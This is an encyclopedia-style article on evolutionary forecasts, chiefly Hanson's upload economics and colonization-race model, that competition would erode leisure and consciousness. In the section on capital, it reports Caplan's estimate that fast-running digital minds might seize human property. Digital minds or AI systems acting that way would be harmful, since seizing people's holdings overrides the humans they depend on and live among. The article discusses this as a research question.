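# Evolutionary forecasts that posthuman competition would erode consciousness, leisure and other valued traits

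## Natural selection applied to preferences and minds

Several writers have used the theory of natural selection to forecast what might come after present-day humans, such as settlers of other stars, minds that run on computers, or machines that build more machines. They worry that unchecked competition among such beings would favor those that put everything into growth. Those that use some of their resources for leisure, art or anything else they enjoy would fall behind, and consciousness itself might turn out to be a disadvantage. Two works shaped the debate. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race to colonize the stars in which only colonists who value speed remain at the front. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that unchecked evolution among minds that can copy themselves could eliminate consciousness and leisure, and that only a single world order could prevent this.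 Later authors have extended the reasoning to competing AI systems.

In this literature, "posthuman" means a successor to humans with abilities far beyond those of anyone alive now. The term covers altered bodies as well as software. An "upload" is a running computer emulation of a particular human brain. Uploads remain hypothetical, but a working one would start with that person's memories and temperament and be about as easy to copy as a file.

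All of this depends on treating what a creature wants as something selection can act on, like the length of a beak.

### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) gave the most cited statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant traits (heredity), and the differences must affect how many descendants individuals leave (differential reproduction). While all three conditions hold, the population changes.

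Natural selection requires neither DNA nor scarcity. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes, other material in the cell or culture. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

One of Lewontin's illustrations is an experiment without organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a copying enzyme and the building blocks of RNA into a test tube, added one RNA molecule as a template, and let copying errors accumulate. One mutant could resist a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. At those rates, an hour with the chemical would raise the ratio of mutants to ordinary molecules by a factor of about 40,000, while an hour without it would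 leave the ratio unchanged. Fitness, the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants, therefore depends on the environment.

Fitness also depends on the rate of reproduction, which the usual verbal summaries tend to leave out. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives the example of two types of cell that each split into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every cell leaves two offspring, so the two types have the same number of offspring per parent. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, about 1.41. After ten days, one A cell has become 1,024 cells and one B cell 32.

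The forecasts run on the same arithmetic over longer periods. Take two types of settler who start with equal holdings. One grows at 5% a year. The other grows at 4%, because it spends the difference on things it enjoys. With continuous compounding their sizes after t years are e^(0.05t) and e^(0.04t), and the slower type's share of the total is

1 / (1 + e^(0.01t)).

That is 27% after 100 years and 0.7% after 500. The two growth rates affect the shares only through the gap between them, so rates of 50% and 49% would give the same result.

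Over those 500 years the slower type has also grown about 485 million times in absolute size, and nobody has starved or conquered it. Whether its shrinking share is a loss depends on whether one cares about how much of the good life exists or about what fraction of the world is living it. If growth has to stop, though, a shrinking share also means shrinking numbers. Suppose resources cap the two types together at a million individuals and the slower type keeps the same relative disadvantage. Its numbers then fall from 500,000 to about 269,000 after a century and 6,700 after five centuries, and they keep falling.

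### Replicators and the gene's-eye view

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Dawkins (1976) guessed that all life in the universe, including any based on silicon or electronic circuits, evolves by the differential survival of replicators. A replicator is anything that is copied with its traits largely intact, and the gene is the one that happens to prevail on Earth. Replicators do well if they last, produce many copies, and are copied accurately.

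The gene's-eye view follows from this. It explains a trait by how well it spreads the replicators behind it, regardless of whether it benefits the organism that carries them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) credits much of the idea to the biologists George Williams and William Hamilton. Lewontin's review gives an example that could not be predicted from what is good for the organism. Certain gene variants in mice reach more than their expected share of a male's sperm, so they spread even though a mouse that inherits two copies dies or is sterile.

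Words like "selfish" are shorthand here. Dawkins said explicitly that genes have no purposes. The genes we observe are simply those whose effects increased their own numbers.

He then argued that a second kind of replicator already exists, which he named the meme. Memes such as tunes, ideas and ways of making pots pass from brain to brain by imitation and compete for people's time and attention. Genes produced the brains that memes depend on, but memes can evolve in ways that don't help genes spread. The forecasts discussed here rely heavily on this last point. If people enjoy things because enjoyment once helped to spread genes, enjoyment may not survive among successors who spread in some other way.

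A forecast that competition will erase some value assumes that the competing values are fairly stable from one generation to the next. Dawkins admitted to being on shaky ground with memes, since people alter ideas as they pass them on. Godfrey-Smith held that selection does not strictly need replicators, only offspring that resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. Williams defined a gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes by itself. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, gives a more useful test of how faithful the copying must be. In the example of the two settlers, if 0.1% of the fast growers take up leisure each year and become slow growers, and nobody switches back, the slow type's share stops falling at 10%. If 1% or more switched each year, the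 fast type would never take over.

In a 2008 Guardian article, quoted in the blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014), Dawkins objected to people importing a garbled version of natural selection into every subject, and advised caution even about the idea that the fittest firms survive in the market. He had used the phrase "Universal Darwinism" in a 1983 paper for the claim that only selection can in principle explain complex adaptation, which Lewens (2021), in *Universal Darwinism*, described as still in dispute. The forecasts don't depend on that claim, because they need only the much weaker assumption that types differ in growth rate and pass on their traits fairly reliably.

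### Preferences that spread their holders

The same argument applies to preferences as to genes. Preferences affect people's behavior, which affects how many descendants, or how much wealth, they leave. If the next generation inherits the preferences, by whatever route, those that get their holders copied persist. In the current version of the argument, which Robson and Robalino (2025) state in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, the type whose pattern of births and deaths gives the fastest growth comes to dominate, whatever mixture the population began with.

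Selection need not produce creatures who want to reproduce. Robson and Robalino explain why people care about food and sex directly, even though only offspring count in evolution. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B has the odds reversed. An individual who tries each option once and keeps whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on the wrong one a third of the time and average about 1.56 offspring. An individual born liking A averages 1.67. Lifetimes are too short and families too small for anybody to learn which option is better, so an inherited taste works better than experiment. But the argument assumes that individuals don't know the consequences of A and B, and a mind that could calculate them would gain much less from the taste.

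Economists first applied selection to firms. According to Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive in markets, regardless of the reasoning behind their success. He added that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals, just as a runner can win a slow race. Milton Friedman went further in 1953 and used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit.

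Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, extended the selection argument from firms to preferences. In their model, population adjusts to the maximum the environment can sustain, and in that equilibrium every agent has the preferences with the highest fitness that resources allow. The survivors act as if they were maximizing the sum of welfare per head across all generations, without discounting later ones. Which preferences are fittest depends on the environment. Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, highlights the model's prediction that harsh environments favour people who like to work and save, which leads to a sparse population with a lot of capital per head.

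Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied wealth instead of births. In their 1992 paper, as their later survey describes it, traders differ in how much they save and how they divide their savings among assets. The market selects for the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of total wealth, and if only one trader uses the best possible rule, that trader ends up owning everything. The winner behaves like someone who saves at least as much as anyone else, has correct beliefs and values each doubling of wealth equally.

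Such a person avoids large gambles even at good odds. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money. Betting everything on heads raises expected wealth by 20% a round, but leaves the gambler only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten rounds. Betting a fifth of one's wealth each time raises expected wealth by only 4% a round, but gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2% a round. Similar reasoning applies to offspring. Robson and Robalino report that selection should make creatures warier of risks that strike everybody at once than of risks each individual runs separately, because separate risks average out across a lineage, while a shared disaster can end it.

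So by 1992 economists had two formal results in which competition picks out particular preferences. Neither supports the slogan that selection always finds the most rational or most efficient type. Blume and Easley's survey lists several failures:

- Efficient firms can lose to inefficient ones, since prices shift as capital moves between them and the ranking of firms by profitability shifts too.
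- If people cannot trade claims on every possible outcome, wrongly optimistic investors can bid asset prices so high that rational investors choose to save less, and the rational ones dwindle.
- If people can trade such claims, attitudes to risk stop mattering for survival, and patience and accurate beliefs decide who lasts.

The subject is still active. Cambridge University Press announced a book-length treatment, Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026), for September 2026.

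### From tastes to machines and uploads

Speculation about machine evolution is much older than this economics. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were developing faster than animals or plants and that people were creating their own successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would take over from DNA-based life as the main line of evolution and described how a surgeon might move a human mind into a computer piece by piece. In 1991 the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. They expected these organisms to evolve quickly because the organisms could pass on improvements acquired during their lifetimes.

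In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (1997) suggested that a rich future civilization would be glorious if its members valued what people value now, and asked whether they would. Drawing on both economics papers, he argued that sexual reproduction should favour people who discount the future by a factor of two per generation, or about 2.3% a year if a generation lasts thirty years. (He credited this to Hansson and Stuart, though the agents in their abstract do not discount later generations at all.) Asexual copying should favour longer horizons, so he expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability). Blume and Easley's later work is consistent with the prediction of patience, but makes the prediction of risk aversion depend on how markets work.

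In *The Great Filter*, first circulated in 1996, Hanson (1998) applied selection to a different puzzle, the absence of any sign of aliens. One common explanation is that advanced civilizations lose interest in expanding. Hanson replied that even if most of a society stays home, a few dissenters will leave if they are free to act on their views, and their descendants will fill the places the others ignored. He cited Hansson and Stuart for the further claim that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or decline to replicate "become outnumbered by others". The citation supports the general logic better than the specific claim, because Hansson and Stuart's model describes a population pressed against its limits, while Hanson's colonists have an open frontier. Hanson cited both economics papers again as precedents for the selection effect in his colonization model, *Burning the Cosmic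 Commons* (1998).

One reply is that intelligent beings could direct their own evolution. Robert Bradbury argued this on another mailing list in July 2003, suggesting that most technological civilizations would reach the same conclusions about which direction to take. Hanson (2003), in *Re: Evolution*, responded by defining "gene" broadly as whatever physically encodes the behaviour a creature passes to its descendants. In most animals this is DNA. In humans it already includes some culture, and in uploads that copy themselves it would include memories and other mental structures. On this definition, a plan for directing one's own evolution is also an inherited trait, and selection acts on such plans because creatures with different plans leave different numbers of descendants.

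Hanson allowed one exception, in which a single power controlling all life on Earth could direct selection as it liked by deciding who lived and who died. But unless it also controlled the rest of the universe, it might eventually have to compete with powers elsewhere, and selection could still determine how much of the universe came to resemble it.

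## Copyable minds and subsistence incomes, 1994 to 2016

Hanson (1994) applied selection to uploads in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, almost ten years before his exchange with Bradbury. He assumed that writing an intelligent program from scratch would prove harder than copying a brain. To copy a brain, engineers would need a scan of all its small units, such as cells or synapses, and a good model of how each unit responds to its neighbours. They would not need to know how the whole brain thinks, just as programmers can move software they do not understand to a new kind of computer.

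### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy that would have her skills and memories but none of her possessions, and she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of wages, since it can start earning at once. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage for contract law has fallen to the lowest income she thinks makes a copy's life worthwhile. Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a small minority of willing ones is enough to push wages down this far, as long as nobody stops them by force and there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

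Suppose 1,000 contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. One upload will make copies of herself until the wage falls to $20,000, when there are 25,000 lawyers. Another will continue until it falls to $8,000, when there are about 156,000 lawyers, at least five in six of them her copies. Each lawyer then earns 92% less than at the start, but their combined income has risen from $100 million to $1.25 billion. Hanson predicted both a steep fall in wages and a rise in total wealth.

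Copying stops when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage, or when copies can no longer pay for their hardware. Hanson thought present-day values would stop it early, because few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence. But he expected those values to change, because the people most willing to live on little would supply most of the copies, and copies keep their original's values far more reliably than children keep their parents'. Investors would speed this change by seeking out such people, who were the most likely to repay a loan.

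Hanson argued that selection would favour uploads who earned the best long-run return on their family's wealth, so he did not conclude that they would become as poor as possible. He treated leisure as an investment. Rest that makes a worker more productive would survive, while "frills" that don't pay for themselves would disappear. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked the company would multiply for a while and then fall behind. Hanson also expected selection to favour people who regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting what happened at a drunken party.

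### Malthus and the last two centuries

In 1798, the English economist Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about ordinary people. He held that the poor could never escape poverty for good, because more of their children would survive whenever their condition improved. Population would then outgrow the food supply, and starvation would push most people back to a subsistence income, barely enough to keep them alive.

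Incomes have mostly risen since then. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), explained that output had grown faster than population. Over the previous three decades, world output had grown by about 3% a year and population by just over 1%, rates at which income per head doubles about every 35 years. Malthus and his followers had expected slower economic growth and faster population growth, and the fall in birth rates in rich countries would have surprised Malthus.

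In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered this escape temporary. He described present-day humans as in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that their inherited desires do not maximize their descendants under modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as he could, and a woman to donate eggs. Few people do this, because most want sex and children of their own to raise, not as many offspring as possible. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expected people to evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control.

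Culture could raise birth rates sooner. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women averaged nine children in the 1953 and 1985 studies he cites. They oppose birth control and regard high fertility as a blessing. With nine children per couple and no losses, 1,000 people would become about 1.8 million in five generations. But Bostrom notes that many Hutterites leave, and if half of every generation left, the total would be only about 58,000.

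Biology also slows population growth, because a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes around fifteen years to mature. In 1994 Hanson thought the economy might soon grow faster than humans could have babies. If so, income per person would have to keep rising, at least until artificial wombs arrived or economic growth ran into limits.

### What copying changes

A copy of an upload is a skilled adult from the moment it is made. Bostrom estimated that an upload population could double in days or less. Widespread reluctance to reproduce would not slow this growth for long, because with such short generations, uploads willing to copy themselves would soon be the majority.

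A welfare state could not keep up with the copying either. A government might guarantee every upload a subsistence income, at an initial cost of a thousandth of total output. If the number of uploads doubled every month, the bill would exceed total output after eleven months, even if output doubled every year, far faster than any real economy has grown. Without the guarantee, copying would slow once the average income fell so low that few uploads could afford another copy.

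Settling space would only postpone the shortage. Even if settlers spread outward at the speed of light, the territory they reach each year is a thin shell around a growing sphere. That shell's volume grows with the square of the elapsed time, while a freely copying population can grow exponentially. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, the territory added each year quadruples and the total grows eightfold, while a population growing by 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times as large.

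These calculations assume that nobody limits reproduction, a condition Bostrom states. He used the argument to make two bleak futures seem less improbable, one in which competition eliminates leisure and another in which it eliminates consciousness.

### The Age of Em

Hanson (2016) returned to uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), in his book *The Age of Em*. It describes an economy in which they do nearly all the work. He assumed that people could scan, copy and run brains cheaply but alter them only slightly, and worked out the rest from standard results in economics and other sciences.

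Hanson predicts that once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and a similar number of small mental adjustments are available, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an upload's hardware and utilities. If that cost is $1,000 a year, almost all uploads will earn at most about $4,000. If scarce hardware raises rents, wages will rise to match, but the extra money will go to the hardware's owners.

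Employers would have little reason to copy anyone but the best worker for a job. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, or one in eight million of those alive today, and he compares them with Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Based on the traits that correlate with productivity, he expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm, as well as married, religious and early risers. They would tend to be workaholics, working perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

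The uploads would spend their leisure in virtual worlds of great comfort and beauty. How much leisure they would have depends on how one counts it. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work. These are copies that start with the working day and end or retire when it finishes. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander described an extreme version in which one upload takes a holiday every day. Each morning an employer makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9% of the copies running at any moment are at work.

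Hanson thinks such lives could well be worth living. Poor uploads need not suffer hunger, sickness, pain or unexpected death, and being poor hurts less when nearly everybody is. Happy people also tend to be more productive, so selection for output should favour people who like their lives. Trillions of inhabitants could be glad to be alive, which would count in the world's favour for anyone who judges it by that number. He asks readers who dislike the prospect to consider it from the residents' point of view before rejecting it.

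Scott Alexander conceded on Slate Star Codex that the utilitarian case is hard to answer, but he still wanted to defend present-day values against a world of people selected to enjoy working all the time. He also thought small adjustments to the brain could change people more than Hanson allowed. The equivalent of a well-targeted stimulant could stop a worker's mind from ever wandering, and an employer with access to a worker's reward centres could make the worker want nothing except the task. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for uploads to lose major human capacities. He considers a weaker inclination towards art, sex or parenting more likely, which would still bear out much of the concern about leisure.

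The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argued on the blog Econlib (2016) that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. His objection to Hanson's forecasts about personality is fair, because traits that correlate with productivity among ordinary workers may not correlate with it among the top one in eight million.

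Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't use pain to make uploads work harder. Hanson notes in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never do this today, which suggests it doesn't help much. Caplan replied that free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear motivated them well enough. Hanson gives a better answer elsewhere in the book, that slavery offers little profit when willing workers cost barely more than their hardware. But this would not protect stolen uploads, and as early as 1994 Hanson warned that pirates might torture millions of illicit copies into working for them.

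### Income from capital and limits on copying

Low wages do not have to mean low incomes. In *Good News About Subsistence*, published on Bet On It, Caplan pointed out that a family can have fewer children and put the savings into land and other assets that gain value as population rises. Its descendants then become a shrinking share of the population without getting poorer or dying out. Hanson had similarly advised readers in 1994 to shift their wealth out of future wages and into funds and real estate. He expected that people who declined to be copied widely would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

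In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles about once a month. Savings of $10,000 that kept pace with it would be worth about $41 million after a year. On Econlib, Caplan called this growth forecast the book's craziest claim, since zoning, natural resources and slow human helpers would all hold growth back. In another post there, he reported that he and Hanson had come close to agreeing that humans could go on living well above subsistence while a far larger number of intelligent machines earned just enough to keep running. This could happen even if growth were slower.

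This only works if the uploads respect human property. Hanson hopes they will, because they would depend on the same courts and markets as humans, and retired uploads would have as much to fear from confiscation. Caplan replied that uploads would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be around 40%. He chose the 0.5% for illustration, but any constant risk per generation would accumulate.

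Capital also protects only people who already own some when wages fall. Hanson recognized this in 1994 and doubted that everyone would diversify in time. If politicians felt forced to act, he advised them to tax uploads and copying rather than ban them, and to give the money to those who lost out, because a ban would give up the growth that could make everyone better off.

Governments could instead limit copying. A country that did so and could defend itself might keep its residents rich, but most uploads would live in places without limits, so the typical income worldwide would still be low. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but he thinks it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In 1994 he predicted that without a world government or firm treaties, some country would go ahead anyway. Bostrom saw this difficulty as a reason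 to want a single world order.

### Emulation and AI in 2026

Hanson's scenario requires uploads to arrive before AI can do the same jobs. In *The Age of Em* he expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come toward human ability in twenty years, and they had answered 5% to 10% of the way. At the lower rate, AI would take 400 years to reach human ability. Alexander objected that AI researchers in published surveys generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, and that Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists how long emulation would take. He added that engineers usually find their own way to do a job before they can copy the biology, as they did with aircraft.

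Alexander's position looks right so far. AI systems now do a good deal of professional work, including much programming, and nobody has emulated a mouse brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The cost of mapping one neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first complete map, of a tiny worm, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Recording neural activity is further behind. No method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

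In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* that the research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and partners had mapped a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*, and programmers soon connected it to video games.

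The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find did not model the whole path from sensation to movement, and the one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track. A wiring diagram shows how many connections link two neurons, but not how strong the connections are, how long signals take to cross them, or what electrical properties the cells have, so modellers have to guess these or fit them to other data. Mineault describes a 2024 model that gave every neuron identical properties and still reproduced some simple behaviours.

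The wage argument applies to any worker that an employer can copy for the price of hardware, whether or not that worker began as a brain scan. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to AI. According to the article, technical progress might hold human wages up for a time, but land and energy are limited, so it is highly plausible that wages will fall below subsistence in the long run. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, also expect full automation to make wages collapse, but they think most people will probably be vastly better off, partly because of income from investments. Investment income, like Caplan's trust fund, helps only people who own assets.

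Hanson's forecast about values is harder to apply to AI systems. His uploads begin with human tastes, and selection then removes the unprofitable ones, whereas an AI system's tastes depend from the start on how its developers trained it.

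## Hanson's 1998 model of a colonization race

Selection in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* works through distance, not through wages as in Hanson's forecasts about uploads. After enough generations, everyone at the front descends from colonists who put speed before everything else. This happens with almost any goals among the first colonists, as long as they don't all want the same thing.

Hanson credits the idea to Carl Feynman, a computer engineer, who had remarked that selection might determine how colonists behave at a distant frontier. In March 1998 Hanson announced a first version of the paper on the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, and he was still defending it there in October 2000. He told the list in *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999) that the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit it. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography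 still lists the paper as unpublished.

### Arguments that selection favours staying home

*Icarus* was a natural choice because it had published a prominent defence of the opposite view in 1981. In *Galactic Civilizations*, the preprint of that article, Newman and Sagan (1978) tried to explain why no aliens have reached Earth even if many civilizations travel between the stars. They modelled colonization as diffusion, the way muskrats spread across a countryside when each animal wanders randomly. In their model, only worlds near the edge of the settled region send out settlers, and a new colony must grow for a long time before it can send any.

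Newman and Sagan doubted that the population of an interstellar civilization could grow much faster than 0.01% a year. They also thought launching one space city of 10,000 people every century would be very difficult. On these figures, the colonization front would move more slowly than the Voyager probes. The nearest civilization, about 210 light-years away, would have to last 30 million years before its settlers reached Earth. If its population did not grow at all, they would take 13 billion years to arrive, roughly the age of the universe.

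They gave several reasons to expect such slow growth. Even a frontier moving at the speed of light cannot keep up with exponential growth for long. They also imagined a society that had abolished ageing, where accidents would be a main cause of death. Interstellar travel would be more dangerous than staying home, so any inherited taste for it would tend to die out.

Hanson opened his paper by quoting two bolder versions of the argument. In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis predicted that the distances between stars would force every civilization to face limits to growth. Only those that gave up material growth for other goals would survive, and they would fill the Galaxy with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". A year earlier, Sagan and Newman had argued that warlike civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent weapons powerful enough to do so, and that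 the societies that last long enough to colonize much of the Galaxy would therefore be the least warlike.

Hanson's model describes selection among colonists who have already left home, favoring those who arrive first, whereas Papagiannis, Sagan and Newman described selection for survival among whole civilizations. Both could happen in the same galaxy, since a few expanding civilizations are enough to fill it. Sagan and Newman saw part of the difficulty for their argument when they wrote that peacefulness would have to extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". Their reasoning works best on a single planet, where one aggressor with the right weapon can kill everyone. Once colonies are light-years apart, an aggressive colony can destroy itself without destroying the others.

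*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) later criticized many arguments of this type for a "monocultural fallacy", and put the longest plausible time for colonizing the Galaxy at under a billion years, less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

### What the model assumes

Hanson calls a colonizing probe a "seed" and a resource-rich place where it can land and grow, such as a star, an "oasis". Seeds land at oases, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that:

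- Colonists differ in what they value, or their values can change, and each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps the place.
- Technology has stopped improving, and space between the oases is much the same everywhere. Oases also start out identical, though he relaxes this later.
- The wave has travelled for many generations without running into another one.

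Hanson did not think these were the only reasonable assumptions. Fixed technology is plausible only in a very distant future, when little physics is left to discover and engineers have explored most possible designs. The large number of generations depends on colonists making short hops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with its own model of long-range colonization, in which generations are few and competition might lead to different strategies.

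In a discussion of the assumption about property rights on the Extropians list, the programmer Wei Dai suggested that colonists could police one another. Hanson replied that catching anybody who slipped ahead of the law-abiding wave would take a great deal of resources, and that the amount would rise roughly exponentially with the length of their lead. Dai then proposed that colonists attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson answered that the police would have to treat every probe that couldn't prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that outlaws who stayed ahead might not care. Even if a whole region kept to its own rules, it would still have to fear falling behind its neighbours.

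Dai pointed out that this fear matters only at the borders between regions, so the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last, but said somebody would have to build a model to find out. He had also told Dai that he left property rights out because, without them, he could predict behaviour from selection alone. If colonists could enforce property rights, their behaviour would depend on what they wanted, which he had no way of knowing.

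In October 2000 another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked why anyone assumed that technologically advanced beings would lose all compassion. Hanson replied that the problem was a lack of means to coordinate and commit. Firms that would all gain from fixing prices still undercut one another, because each gains by cheating and none can bind the rest. A single colonizing agency could assign places in advance and take its time, but only if no "sooners" got ahead of it. (The original Sooners were settlers who entered Oklahoma before the 1889 land rush legally began.) To stop sooners, the agency would have to project force farther and faster than reproducing colonists could move, which Hanson found hard to imagine. Coordination was also the central question in Hanson's (2008) revision of the argument.

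### Speed at the leading edge

Suppose that each colony launches all its seeds at once. The number it can expect to deliver alive to the next group of oases is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A(bx)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the distance a seed flies, and T is the time from one landing to the next.
- v is the seed's speed, so x/v is the time in flight. The rest of T, which Hanson calls s, is the time the colony spends growing at its oasis.
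- R(s) is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds after growing for a time s, once it has paid for a launcher.
- C is the cost of one seed, which depends on its speed and its hardness. Hardness means how well it withstands dust grains and cosmic rays.
- A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive the flight. It rises with bx, where b measures how quickly danger builds up with distance. Harder seeds have a lower b.

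R/C is therefore the number of seeds the colony launches, and dividing that by A gives the number that survive. At the very front every oasis is still empty, so every surviving seed has a place to land.

If G were greater than 1, colonies could regularly multiply while keeping their place at the front. Some colonists could then convert the surplus into speed, by leaving a little earlier or flying a little farther, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new front. At a stable front no such surplus remains, and the colonists there are the ones who

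maximize x/T subject to G ≥ 1.

The value of this maximum is w, the speed of the wave. To find it, consider the growth rate of ln G. An extra year between landings adds (ln R)′, the growth rate of the colony's resources when it launches. An extra light-year, flown in the same total time, costs the colony 1/v years of growth, and also kills a further fraction b·(ln A)′ of the seeds. At the best combination of x and T, the rate at which colonists can trade distance for time has to equal the speed of the wave, or they could go faster by adjusting one against the other. Hanson writes this first-order condition as

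w = −(ln G)_T / (ln G)_x,

where the subscripts stand for the rate of change with respect to time and distance. Filling in the two effects gives

1/w = 1/v + b·(ln A)′/(ln R)′.

The left side is the number of years the wave takes to advance one light-year. This includes both the flight time and the time needed to grow enough extra seeds to replace those that die on the way, so seeds always fly faster than the wave.

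### A worked example

Hanson gave no numbers for these functions. In October 2000 he was still asking the list for someone with an engineering bent to make first estimates of growth, seed costs and mortality. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

Let a colony's resources be R = (s/100)^10, with s in years and one unit of resources buying one seed (C = 1). A colony can then afford its first seed after a century and about a thousand after two. Let seeds fly at half the speed of light and die at a constant rate of 0.1 per light-year, so that A = e^(0.1x). At the front G = 1, which means

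(s/100)^10 = e^(0.1x), or x = 100 ln(s/100).

The time between landings is T = s + 2x. Maximizing the wave's speed, x/T, is equivalent to maximizing x/s, which gives an optimal s of 100 times e, or 272 years. Each colony therefore waits 272 years, then launches about 22,000 seeds on a 200-year flight of 100 light-years. On average, one survives to found a new colony. The wave covers 100 light-years every 472 years, a speed of 0.212c. In the model, each light-year of advance takes 2 years of flying and 2.72 years of growing.

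If some colonists divert part of their resources to other things, such as art, leisure or a comfortable life for those who stay, they have to wait longer to launch the same 22,000 seeds.

| Share of resources diverted | Wait at each oasis | Wave speed | Loss of speed | Distance behind after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272 years | 0.212c | None | None |
| 10% | 275 years | 0.211c | 0.6% | 1,300 light-years |
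| 50% | 291 years | 0.204c | 4% | 8,400 light-years |
| 90% | 342 years | 0.184c | 13% | 27,500 light-years |

The loss of speed is small because resources grow so steeply in this example. A colony that diverts 90% of its resources can make up the difference by staying only 26% longer. If resources grew as (s/100)^3 instead, diverting 90% would reduce the speed by 49%.

But even a small loss is enough to drop colonists from the front. After a million years, those who divert 10% of their resources are thirteen hops behind, in territory that others reached first. They could try to keep up by launching on schedule with fewer seeds, but each colony would then leave only 0.9 successors on average. Out of a million such colonies at the front, about 27 would remain after 100 generations, or 47,000 years. The effect depends heavily on having a rival. A civilization that expanded alone could spend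 half its resources on enjoying itself and still spread at 96% of the maximum speed.

### Hard seeds, late launches and the gene's-eye view

At the front, growth at the oases is very rapid and losses between them are equally heavy, so hardness is extremely valuable. With constant mortality, doubling a seed's hardness replaces A by its square root. Hanson therefore calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are twice as penetrating again. In the example, 148 seeds of double hardness could replace 22,000 plain ones, so colonists would be willing to use up to 148 times as many resources on each. If the extra hardness required no extra resources, the wave would speed up from 0.212c to 0.298c. Better shielding would therefore increase speed far more than giving up every luxury in the table.

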